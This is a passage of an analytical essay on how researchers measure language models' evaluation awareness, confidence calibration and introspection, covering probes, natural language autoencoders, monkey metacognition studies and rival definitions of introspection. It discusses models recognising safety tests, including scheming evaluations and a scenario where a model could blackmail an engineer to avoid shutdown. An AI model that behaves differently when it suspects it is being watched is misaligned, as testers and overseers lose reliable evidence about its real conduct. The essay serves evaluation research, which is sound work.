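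The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Its test examples came from the same four collections as its training examples, so it could have learned the peculiarities of each collection. It labelled every casual evaluation correctly, but those were the first lines of dialogues, and it isn't obvious why such a line would seem like a test. Neither probe flagged any prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests, though safety researchers use both sets as tests.

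Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts to check the models' answers instead of their hidden states. On chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection, the best of 37 open models had scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the controlled prompts, the best score was 0.622, from Gemma 3 1B. This was one of the smallest models, so its score may have been partly luck. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, which are both close to what guessing would give.

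Format is still a legitimate clue despite these results. A person who receives a question with options A to D will reasonably suspect an exam, and would probably mistake a real request in that format for one, as the ordinary probe did. Nobody could distinguish a test from an identical real conversation, so every score above chance depends on some clue. But a model or probe that relies on layout alone will miss any test with a different layout. Its score on ordinary benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to whether it would recognise a realistic safety test.

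Researchers can measure how much the layout contributes to a probe's score by training a classifier on features of the text, such as punctuation and answer options, without running the tested model. If this input-only baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has used the information.

The same objection applies to claims about model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that signals of evaluation awareness grow with model size, following a power law, but larger models might simply represent layouts more distinctly. When Nayan and colleagues measured models' answers instead, a tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07, while fine-tuning a model to follow instructions raised it by between 0.05 and 0.17.

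### Asking, reading and decoding

Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may make it suspect one when it otherwise would not. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly for this reason. If the question raises every score by the same amount, the order of the transcripts stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But if it makes the model suspicious mainly of unusual real conversations, the AUROC will be wrong too. Nobody has ruled out that a model might also answer dishonestly. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, which makes sense only if the model answers honestly.

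A tester can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, rather than asking the models directly. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluation in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention evaluation less than 1% of the time.

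Researchers often treat these figures as a lower limit, since a model could notice a test without mentioning it. But the figures could also be too high. A program that starts every answer with "This may be a test" would voice awareness in 100% of evaluations, so testers also have to count how often a model voices the same suspicion in real use.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with what a probe could decode. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Tim Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. For each layer, they averaged the differences between the paired hidden states to get a direction v, and scored a new prompt with hidden state h by how far it lay along that direction:

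> score = h·v / ‖v‖

At the best layer, the probe separated the prompts of an honesty benchmark from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark contained no sign of evaluation awareness, according to another model that graded them. The probe also didn't predict which prompts would produce responses that did contain such signs. The correlation between the probe's scores and the grader's ratings never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction.

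This disagreement may be smaller than it looks. One of the models, Nemotron, showed any sign of awareness in only 0.17% of 3,000 responses, or about five, too few to reveal much of a relationship. Also, all the prompts in that comparison were evaluations, and a probe that perfectly distinguished tests from real use might still be unable to rank one test against another.

Heidari and colleagues then pushed the hidden states towards the evaluation end of the direction. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the average awareness grade by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction is linked to talk about testing. But this doesn't show that the model was silently aware of being tested beforehand, just as getting a model to mention bread by adding a pattern for "bread" wouldn't show that it had already been thinking about bread.

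In a different experiment, a model's hidden states seemed to contain far more information than its answers did. Nayan and colleagues added misleading text to the questions about oversight until Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the changes destroyed the model's answer but not its representation. However, the changes they describe mostly put text before or after the original question, so the probe could still detect the question itself. A probe built from average differences, like Heidari and colleagues', stayed near chance. The successful probe may have learned what the two sets of questions were about.

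If these methods measured one ability, models that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures and found only one significant correlation among the 15 pairs, between recognising evaluations and how much the framing of harmful requests affects behaviour. Scores on the chat transcripts correlated at −0.18 with scores on the format-controlled prompts and at −0.11 with probe scores. With only about 32 to 36 models, the results are compatible with a weak positive relationship but not with close agreement. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, the measures show very poor convergent validity.

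### Turning hidden states into words

A probe can find only what its designer trained it to find. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes hidden states in ordinary English without being told what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives a hidden state h and writes a short description z. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the hidden state. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error,

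> ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have preserved much of the information in h. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained the copies on summaries of text, so they tended to write English. The descriptions still contain made-up claims, such as references to documents the model never saw. Broad themes are more often correct than specific details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than those that appear once.

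One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in a position to blackmail an engineer called Kyle, who is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about being tested, but the descriptions of its hidden states included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To check that this wasn't a lucky invention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to 16 evaluations and to real use. They described the hidden states at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if a grader found recognition of a test in any description. The rate of aware responses was above 5% on ten evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced awareness. Among 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

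Flagging a response when any one of 50 descriptions matches makes false alarms more likely. If the grader wrongly matched one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The comparison with real use is therefore essential, but two sessions out of 50 gives only a rough estimate of the rate there. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from real use.

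The researchers also made changes that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. On six evaluations, adding a direction associated with being tested raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it, even on evaluations where the model never said it suspected a test. They then rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

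On the blackmail test, the model voiced awareness of being tested more often than the descriptions showed it, partly because they covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's own remark about a test didn't mention one. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions, and warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

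They still see advantages over asking the model afterwards. A follow-up question lets the model connect clues it hadn't connected while responding, and it may not answer honestly. The describing copy receives one hidden state at a time, so it should have less opportunity to work out something new. That is reasonable, but the copy is a language model that can recognize benchmarks, and it could guess from the subject of a conversation that the model is being tested.

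Anthropic's general-audience announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Some of the descriptions counted as awareness are more modest. One stated that a task was consistent with the format of a well-known coding benchmark, and another mentioned the conventions of a particular multiple-choice exam. Someone can recognise an exam question in a textbook without believing that they are sitting an exam. Making the chemistry question more realistic also removed its exam format, so either change could have caused the fall in measured awareness.

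Devbunova's real requests in benchmark format would help show whether the method detects awareness of being tested or just the benchmark format. If the descriptions flagged those requests as often as they flag real benchmarks, the method would mostly be detecting the format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards. Such conversations can look like safety tests, but measured awareness in them was low. That is encouraging for the results on safety tests, but it doesn't settle what the method detects on exams.

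## Confidence: knowing what one knows

A model may label a question as a test because it looks like an exam question, and it may report low confidence in its answer because the question looks hard. Anyone else could make both judgments by reading the question. So when a model reports 90% confidence and answers correctly, the tester still has to find out whether the 90% reflects something about the model or only something about the question.

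### Two hundred questions

Researchers judge confidence in two main ways. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its success rates, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because they give 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one.

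A simple program can also produce perfectly calibrated confidence scores that don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A program that prints "60%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, because 120 of the 200 answers are right, but it gives easy and hard questions the same score.

A better program prints "sure" after every easy question and "unsure" after every hard one. Researchers can measure its discrimination by the same AUROC, or area under the curve (AUC), that they use for evaluation awareness, but here it compares the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. Of the 120 right answers, 90 are "sure", and of the 80 wrong answers, 70 are "unsure":

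> right answer has higher confidence: 90/120 × 70/80 = 0.656
>
> tie: (90/120 × 10/80) + (30/120 × 70/80) = 0.313
>
> AUC = 0.656 + ½ × 0.313 = 0.81

The curve in the name plots the share of right answers that pass a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers that pass, as a researcher lowers the threshold. Guessing gives a diagonal line with an area of 0.50 beneath it.

The program prints "sure" for every easy question and "unsure" for every hard one. Its AUC is 0.81 overall but only 0.50 within each group, where every comparison is a tie. If it printed "90%" and "30%" instead, it would also be perfectly calibrated. It does well on both measures by using the difficulty of the questions, without any information about itself.

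A system that expects to get 30% of hard questions right knows something about itself, like a person who knows they are bad at geography. But a teacher with the person's exam results knows it too, and it wouldn't help the person notice that one particular answer was a guess.

### Monkeys that skip the test

Psychologists have had a similar argument about animals. In 2001, Robert Hampton tested whether rhesus monkeys know when they remember something. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials it could decline the memory test and take a less preferred food. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys' memory got worse with longer delays, but they declined tests after long delays and stayed accurate on the tests they chose to take.

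Their accuracy after long delays is the most important result. A monkey could learn to avoid long delays in the same way that the program learns to print "unsure" after hard questions, but then it would do no better on the long-delay tests it chose than on the ones it had to take. Hampton's monkeys seem to have used something that varied from trial to trial, such as the strength of the memory.

In another kind of experiment, a monkey judges, for example, which of two lines is longer. It gets food if it is right and a time-out if wrong, but it can also press a symbol to skip to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often when the lines are harder to tell apart. Some psychologists concluded that the monkeys were aware of their own uncertainty.

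The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed a simpler reading in 2008. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, develop it by distinguishing first-order thoughts, which are about the world, from higher-order thoughts, which are about one's own mind. "The left-hand line is longer" is first-order, while "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is higher-order. They argue that a monkey facing a difficult pair prefers to skip because it expects either choice to lead to a time-out. On this reading, the monkey is responding to risk and needs no thoughts about its own mind.

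Carruthers and Williams cite an experiment with capuchin monkeys, which seldom skipped difficult trials when there were two options and a guess would be right half the time. The monkeys started to skip when there were six options and guessing was much riskier. Carruthers and Williams also describe a study in which people took both a skipping test like the monkeys' and an ordinary test of how well they judged their confidence. Scores on the two tests barely correlated, so the tests would do badly by Campbell and Fiske's standards. Carruthers and Williams concede that people might have two separate kinds of self-monitoring, but see little reason to think so.

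An even simpler explanation is that the animals learn which responses pay. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple learning model could reproduce the skipping pattern, even in an experiment that delayed feedback to make such learning harder. The basic idea is to store a value V for each response to each stimulus and update it after each result r:

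> V ← V + α(r − V)

where α sets the speed of learning. If food counts as 1 and a time-out as −1, then choosing a line with a probability p of being right has an average value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Suppose skipping is worth 0.2, because it brings the next chance of food sooner. The program will learn to skip whenever p is below 0.6. It looks like an animal that knows when it is uncertain, but it contains only a table of average payoffs.

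Later experiments tested whether monkeys that had learned to skip would also skip on new tasks, where such a table would be useless. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot explain all the results, but finds no type of experiment that entirely rules out explanations without metacognition. A defender of Carruthers could say that a faint memory produces a weak expectation of food. Even so, the monkey would be using a state that an observer couldn't see, which is more than the "sure" and "unsure" program does.

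### What meta-d′ corrects for

A system that is better at a task usually has a higher AUC for confidence too, because information that helps it find the answer also helps it judge whether the answer is right. Psychologists use a measure called meta-d′ to correct for this. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The hit rate is the proportion of written sentences that the system calls written, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of spoken sentences that it calls written. Its ability at the task is

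> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, d′ is 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the system's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of it is lost. In principle, a general tendency to be over- or underconfident doesn't affect the measure.

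Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three such tasks of at least 10,000 sentences each, and asked them to rate their confidence on a five-point scale. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. The correction mattered because AUC correlated with d′ at 0.9 and once ranked two results in the opposite order from the M-ratio.

But meta-d′ doesn't correct for a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose a system with no preference between two answers gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 60 of 100 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so its d′ is 1.35. If a program prints "sure" for only the easy questions, 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers will be marked "sure". An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 1.72 to match this. The M-ratio is therefore about 1.3, above the supposed optimum of 1, even though the labels don't distinguish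 right answers from wrong ones within either group.

The sentences in a real task probably vary in difficulty too. Servajean and Servajean deliberately avoid claiming that the models truly monitor themselves. They argue that users mainly need the models' confidence to predict accuracy, whatever process produces it. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to trust an answer, but not for measuring self-knowledge.

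Meta-d′ is also a poor fit for open-ended questions, which don't have two fixed answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) instead measures how much confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, as a fraction of that uncertainty. This avoids some of meta-d′'s assumptions, but the program from the original example, which got 90 answers right in one group and 30 in the other, would still score 0.30 overall and 0 within each group.

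### From stated confidence to choices

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Models fine-tuned to be helpful and harmless seemed less well calibrated, but adjusting one setting mostly fixed this. This easy fix is another reason not to equate calibration with self-knowledge. If the answers a model gives with "99%" confidence are right 70% of the time, a researcher can replace "99%" with "70%" without the model learning anything. Liu and colleagues describe overconfidence as well documented in more recent models, so these models often need such a correction.

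Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would know the answer. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the estimate was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers added a relevant Wikipedia article. A system that knows what it knows should respond this way, but anyone could see that the article made the question easier.

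They recognised this problem and compared two models, A and B, which had the same design but different training data. On trivia questions that only A got right, A's estimates averaged 0.463 and B's averaged 0.409. On those that only B got right, A's averaged 0.408 and B's averaged 0.477. So the estimates were specific to each model, but only slightly.

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman scored models' choices, as Hampton did with monkeys, and ignored what the models said about their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, whose record it has seen. The aim is to maximise the team's score, so the model should give the teammate the questions it would probably get wrong.

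Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's answers in an earlier test. He used statistics to remove the effects of public clues, including a question's topic and length and, for some models, their own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between answering a question and having got it right before was at most 0.3. A more sensitive measure, how evenly a model had originally spread its probabilities over the possible answers, had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with the best model's decisions.

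The models also misused public clues. Several passed on questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than both the model and its teammate would have done alone, and it did so on two of the four sets.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has already answered, but not the answer it gave. Ackerman tells it that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said. As a baseline, he subtracted the rate at which answers changed when he told models only that their response had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. In the multiple-choice tests, only three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) had results on both question sets that he couldn't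 explain by random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise.

The Second Chance Game is a better test of self-knowledge in one respect, because a model can't succeed just by knowing that a question is hard. However, a model might succeed by avoiding whatever answer a typical language model would give. The Delegate Game has a similar weakness, because a question can be hard in ways that Ackerman's list of clues doesn't capture.

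### Can another model predict the errors?

A more general way to separate self-knowledge from knowledge of how difficult the questions are is to have a second model predict the first model's errors from the same questions, as an outside-observer baseline.

In the original example, a second model that could recognise hard questions would reach an AUC of 0.81, so the first would have to beat that. Suppose the first is always more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, but can also partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones within each group. If its AUC within each group is w, its overall AUC is

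> 0.656 + 0.313w

Increasing w from 0.50 to 0.70 would raise the overall AUC only from 0.81 to about 0.88. A real ability to notice one's own errors can therefore have only a small effect on the overall score.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly, without showing them its answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well. The similar scores are therefore not strong evidence against self-knowledge, because we can't tell from them whether either model learned anything useful. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' work, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

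In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a small advantage for self-prediction, measured by AUC. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, the model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe could predict one model's success fairly well by detecting signs of the other's.

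The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now gave better predictions, but the advantage was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC for the three main models when the comparison included a larger fourth model. Mathematical questions showed no reliable advantage. This makes sense if a model's success with facts depends on what it happened to memorise, while the difficulty of a maths problem is mostly visible in the problem itself.

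This comparison puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign of the other model's own success is now misleading. But that can happen only if the other model's hidden states contain information about its own success, which would also be a kind of model-specific knowledge.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, whereas Ackerman's games test whether the model uses it. Combining the two methods would be more informative. A second model, trained on the first one's past results, could decide which questions the first should pass to its teammate. If the first model made better decisions about itself than the second did, especially on questions where the two models' results differ, that would be evidence of privileged access, and the difficulty of the questions would not easily explain the advantage.

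## Competing definitions of introspection

Many researchers would call it introspection if a model judged its own answers better than any outsider with the same public information could. Others would first want to know how the model did it, and some would accept less. The dispute is partly about a word, but a researcher's definition also determines which simple systems a test has to exclude.

Three cases are useful for comparing the definitions. Each involves a correct report about oneself, and hardly anyone would call it introspection:

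- A mercury thermometer shows its own temperature.
- A sentiment classifier reads a film review, computes a number for how positive the review is, and prints "My positivity score is high" if the number is above a threshold.
- An experimenter measures a sleeping patient's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He reads it and correctly says, "I have a fever."

### Six definitions

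In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) wanted a definition loose enough to cover animals, AI systems and aliens. They define introspection as any process by which a cognitive system represents its own current mental states, as long as the system can use the information to control its behaviour at the time. For example, someone who notices a strong temptation to start an argument can leave the room. The system doesn't have to recognise these states as mental, and it may work them out the same way it works out what others are thinking.

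The thermometer doesn't meet the definition because it has no mental states, and the patient doesn't meet it because a fever isn't a mental state. The classifier is a borderline case because Kammerer and Frankish include AI analogues of mental states, and someone might describe the classifier's score as the analogue of an opinion.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. If the definition applies to other systems too, all three cases meet it. The mercury's temperature causes the reading, the score causes the printed message, and the fever causes the patient's statement by way of the thermometer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters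 for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the patient example to make this point. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that the definition needs more detail about the causal process, because one can easily think of processes that shouldn't count.

By Binder and colleagues' definition, a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. Knowing that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 doesn't count, because many models could work it out. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" doesn't count if M1's training included plenty of negative feedback on its multiplication, because M2 could draw the same conclusion. The same statement might count if M1's training had not included that feedback.

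Oddly, the thermometer meets this definition, because M2 couldn't work out today's temperature from any record of how the thermometer was made. The classifier mostly doesn't meet it, because M2 can read the review too. Nor does the patient, if M2 can also see the thermometer.

Song and colleagues require introspection to yield information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party who uses the same amount of computation or less and has no special knowledge of the situation. A patient who reads their temperature off a thermometer does not meet this requirement, because a nurse could read it just as well. A thermometer and a classifier also fail, because a second thermometer in the same room would do as well as the first, and a copy of the classifier would compute the same score.

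Lindsey sets out four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the model describes its internal state correctly.
2. Grounding: if the state had been different, the description would have been different too.
3. Internality: the state influences the description from inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: before or while it describes the state, the model internally represents the fact that it is in that state.

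Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with a model that begins a sentence "I am thinking about". An experimenter stimulates neurons that push the model towards the word "love", and it completes the sentence with that word. The statement is true, and the stimulated neurons caused it, but the model may not have registered anything about its own state until it produced the word. The thermometer and the classifier fail in the same way. The patient fails the internality criterion because he relies on an external instrument.

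Singh and colleagues set two requirements for introspection in what they call the strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the report depends on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second is that the report comes from second-order computation, in which the model represents its own task-related representations. They point out that every computation in a language model uses hidden states, including ordinary sentiment analysis, yet nobody thinks a model introspects when it says that a review is positive, even if "My" is added to the message.

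| Definition | Thermometer | Classifier | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kammerer and Frankish | No | Borderline | No |
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | Mostly no | No, if M2 sees the thermometer |
| Song and colleagues | No | No, if others can run a copy | No |
| Lindsey | No | No | No |
| Singh and colleagues | No | No | No |

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

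Comșa and Shanahan's main example concerns a setting called the sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with heat. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

where T is the temperature. Suppose the best token scores 2 points more than the runner-up. It is then about 55 times as likely as the runner-up when T is 0.5, but only about 4 times as likely when T is 1.5. When T is 0, the software always picks the best token. Higher temperatures therefore make the text more varied and eventually less coherent.

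People have no temperature setting, so a model can't describe its own by imitating what people write about themselves. It also can't have learned the current value in training, because users can set a different temperature for each conversation. Comșa and Shanahan contrast the temperature example with a case they reject, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing.

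They then asked an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, to estimate its temperature. It usually denied having one and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. It did better when they told it to first write a short sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

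The model wasn't always right, and Comșa and Shanahan didn't measure how often it was right. They offer these answers as examples of minimal introspection because the temperature influenced the sentence, which influenced the answer.

Song and colleagues suspected that the model was only judging how creative the sentence was. The old Gemini models were no longer available, so they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (World of Warcraft creatures). They ran every combination three times at each temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature was.

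This is a problem even under the lightweight definition. A model that writes a crazy sentence at a temperature of 0 and answers "HIGH" is wrong. If it writes a factual sentence at 0 and answers "LOW", it is right, but it would probably have given the same answer at 2, so the temperature doesn't explain its answer. Comșa and Shanahan gave no instructions about style and chose a model whose writing varied more with the temperature, so their own examples may still meet their definition.

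In another study, Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own temperature more accurately than other models can judge it. They took the sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and asked all four models to judge the temperature from the prompt and the sentence. The models' original reports about themselves were no more accurate than other models' judgements.

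However, none of these judgements was more accurate than random guessing. The study therefore found no evidence of privileged access, but the task may have been too hard for any model to show an advantage. In principle, a model could have such an advantage. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network can't detect the setting directly. But it could detect that the software kept choosing tokens it had given low probabilities, which would suggest a high temperature. Another model would have computed different probabilities, so it would be less able to detect this.

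### Privileged access to a random number

Song and colleagues have a practical reason for requiring an advantage over outsiders. If another model can do equally well with the same text, asking a model about itself is no different from using an external evaluator. But a system can have a large advantage without doing anything interesting:

```python
import secrets

number = secrets.randbelow(10**20)
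print("My secret number is", number)
print("Its type is", type(number).__name__)
```

This program picks a whole number below 10²⁰ and reports it correctly. An outsider has one chance in 10²⁰ of guessing it, and searching the computer's memory would take far more computation than printing the number. The report therefore seems to meet Song and colleagues' definition, Binder and colleagues' definition, and the lightweight one. It also meets Lindsey's first three criteria.

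In a footnote, Song and colleagues anticipate a similar case, in which a model has an efficient shortcut to the value of one neuron. They agree that this wouldn't intuitively be introspection, perhaps because the state is too "low level", and say they could amend the definition to exclude such states. They would then need a rule for deciding which states are too low level, which they don't provide.

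The definition is also unclear about what the third party may do. Taken literally, it may be impossible to meet, because a third party could ask the model and get the same answer with the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues presumably don't mean to allow this, since the third party would be relying on the model's own introspection. But then they also need to say whether the third party may run a copy of the model or look at its hidden states.

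*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) limits what the outside observer can see much more. It defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model's internal states encode the quantity and the model can access it, but an observer who sees only the input and output texts can't reliably recover it.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its hidden states at one of them, and asked it which one. In the best setting, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing and 99.1% for a simple probe of its hidden states. The text was the same wherever the alteration was, so the model has privileged access by Aoki and colleagues' standard. It may not by Song and colleagues' standard, because a probe takes very little compute to run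 once the model has computed its hidden states.

A defender of the model could reply that the probe had special knowledge of the situation, since Rubin and colleagues trained each probe on 288 labelled trials while the model had no examples in its prompt. They conclude only that the model's success needn't imply broader access to its own computation. A probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even before the model had any training, so the alteration leaves easily detected traces.

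Aoki and colleagues used their stricter standard to test whether models can control their internal states. They told each model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without explaining that the score came from a probe of its hidden states. An observer could not infer from the sentence what the score rewarded. In four models, any signs of control were small and inconsistent. For one set of sentences, the probe measured positive sentiment, which rose over the turns at the middle layer even when the score rewarded negative sentiment or was random. A model could fail this test and still be able to report its states, but the design shows how testers can prevent a model from succeeding through its choice of words.

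### Representations of representations

The secret-number program seems to lack what Singh and colleagues call second-order computation, which they compare to "reflection" in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

The program's last line does obtain such a description. It looks up the type of `number` and prints "Its type is int", meaning that `number` is an integer. If that were enough, anyone could add second-order computation to a program with one line of code. Singh and colleagues would probably reply that nothing in the program uses the description as information about the program. They say a model would provide better evidence if it used a representation of its own processing to hedge its answers or correct its confidence, and if the representation also worked for new kinds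 of abnormality in its processing.

Researchers also disagree about whether predicting one's own answer involves second-order computation. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked whether its next number would be even might silently compute the number and then check whether it is even. Singh and colleagues accept that this self-simulation could involve privileged access but consider it first-order, because the model only examines the number and doesn't represent the process that produced it. Lindsey prefers to call such abilities self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) instead defines introspection as latent reasoning over a model's own policy (how the model responds to inputs), so self-simulation would presumably count. It finds that frontier models have privileged access to their policies, but the survey *Agentic Large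 Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order computation. Accurate reports aren't enough to show it, because the threshold rule can produce them too. Philosophers also disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of a creature trained to call out when it sees red. Its calls would be the same whether it was responding to a red apple or to a representation of its own experience of red.

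The abstract of *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) is more optimistic about behavioural tests, suggesting that methods for measuring how well people judge their own performance can separate introspection from response biases and first-order processes. These methods can rule out particular alternatives. But mixing easy and hard questions can inflate the M-ratio, a measure from this field, and someone can usually think of another first-order explanation. Singh and colleagues expect that researchers will also have to study the model's internal mechanism.

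Another objection is that people might not meet the second-order requirement. According to Carruthers, people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. The philosopher Alex Byrne thinks people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. For example, someone could find out whether they believe it will rain by looking at the sky, without needing to inspect a belief. If either philosopher is right, human self-knowledge may not depend on a special faculty for monitoring the mind.

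Singh and colleagues know about these theories and set them aside. They address the claim that language models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states, and they consider introspection by inference easier to achieve. Their conditions are a fair test of this strong claim, but a model that fails them may still know itself as well as a person does.

### Three objections to the lightweight account

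Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* argues that the looser definitions leave out what is essential to introspection. It treats Kammerer and Frankish's definition and Comșa and Shanahan's as versions of one lightweight account, and makes three objections to it, each meant to be sufficient alone.

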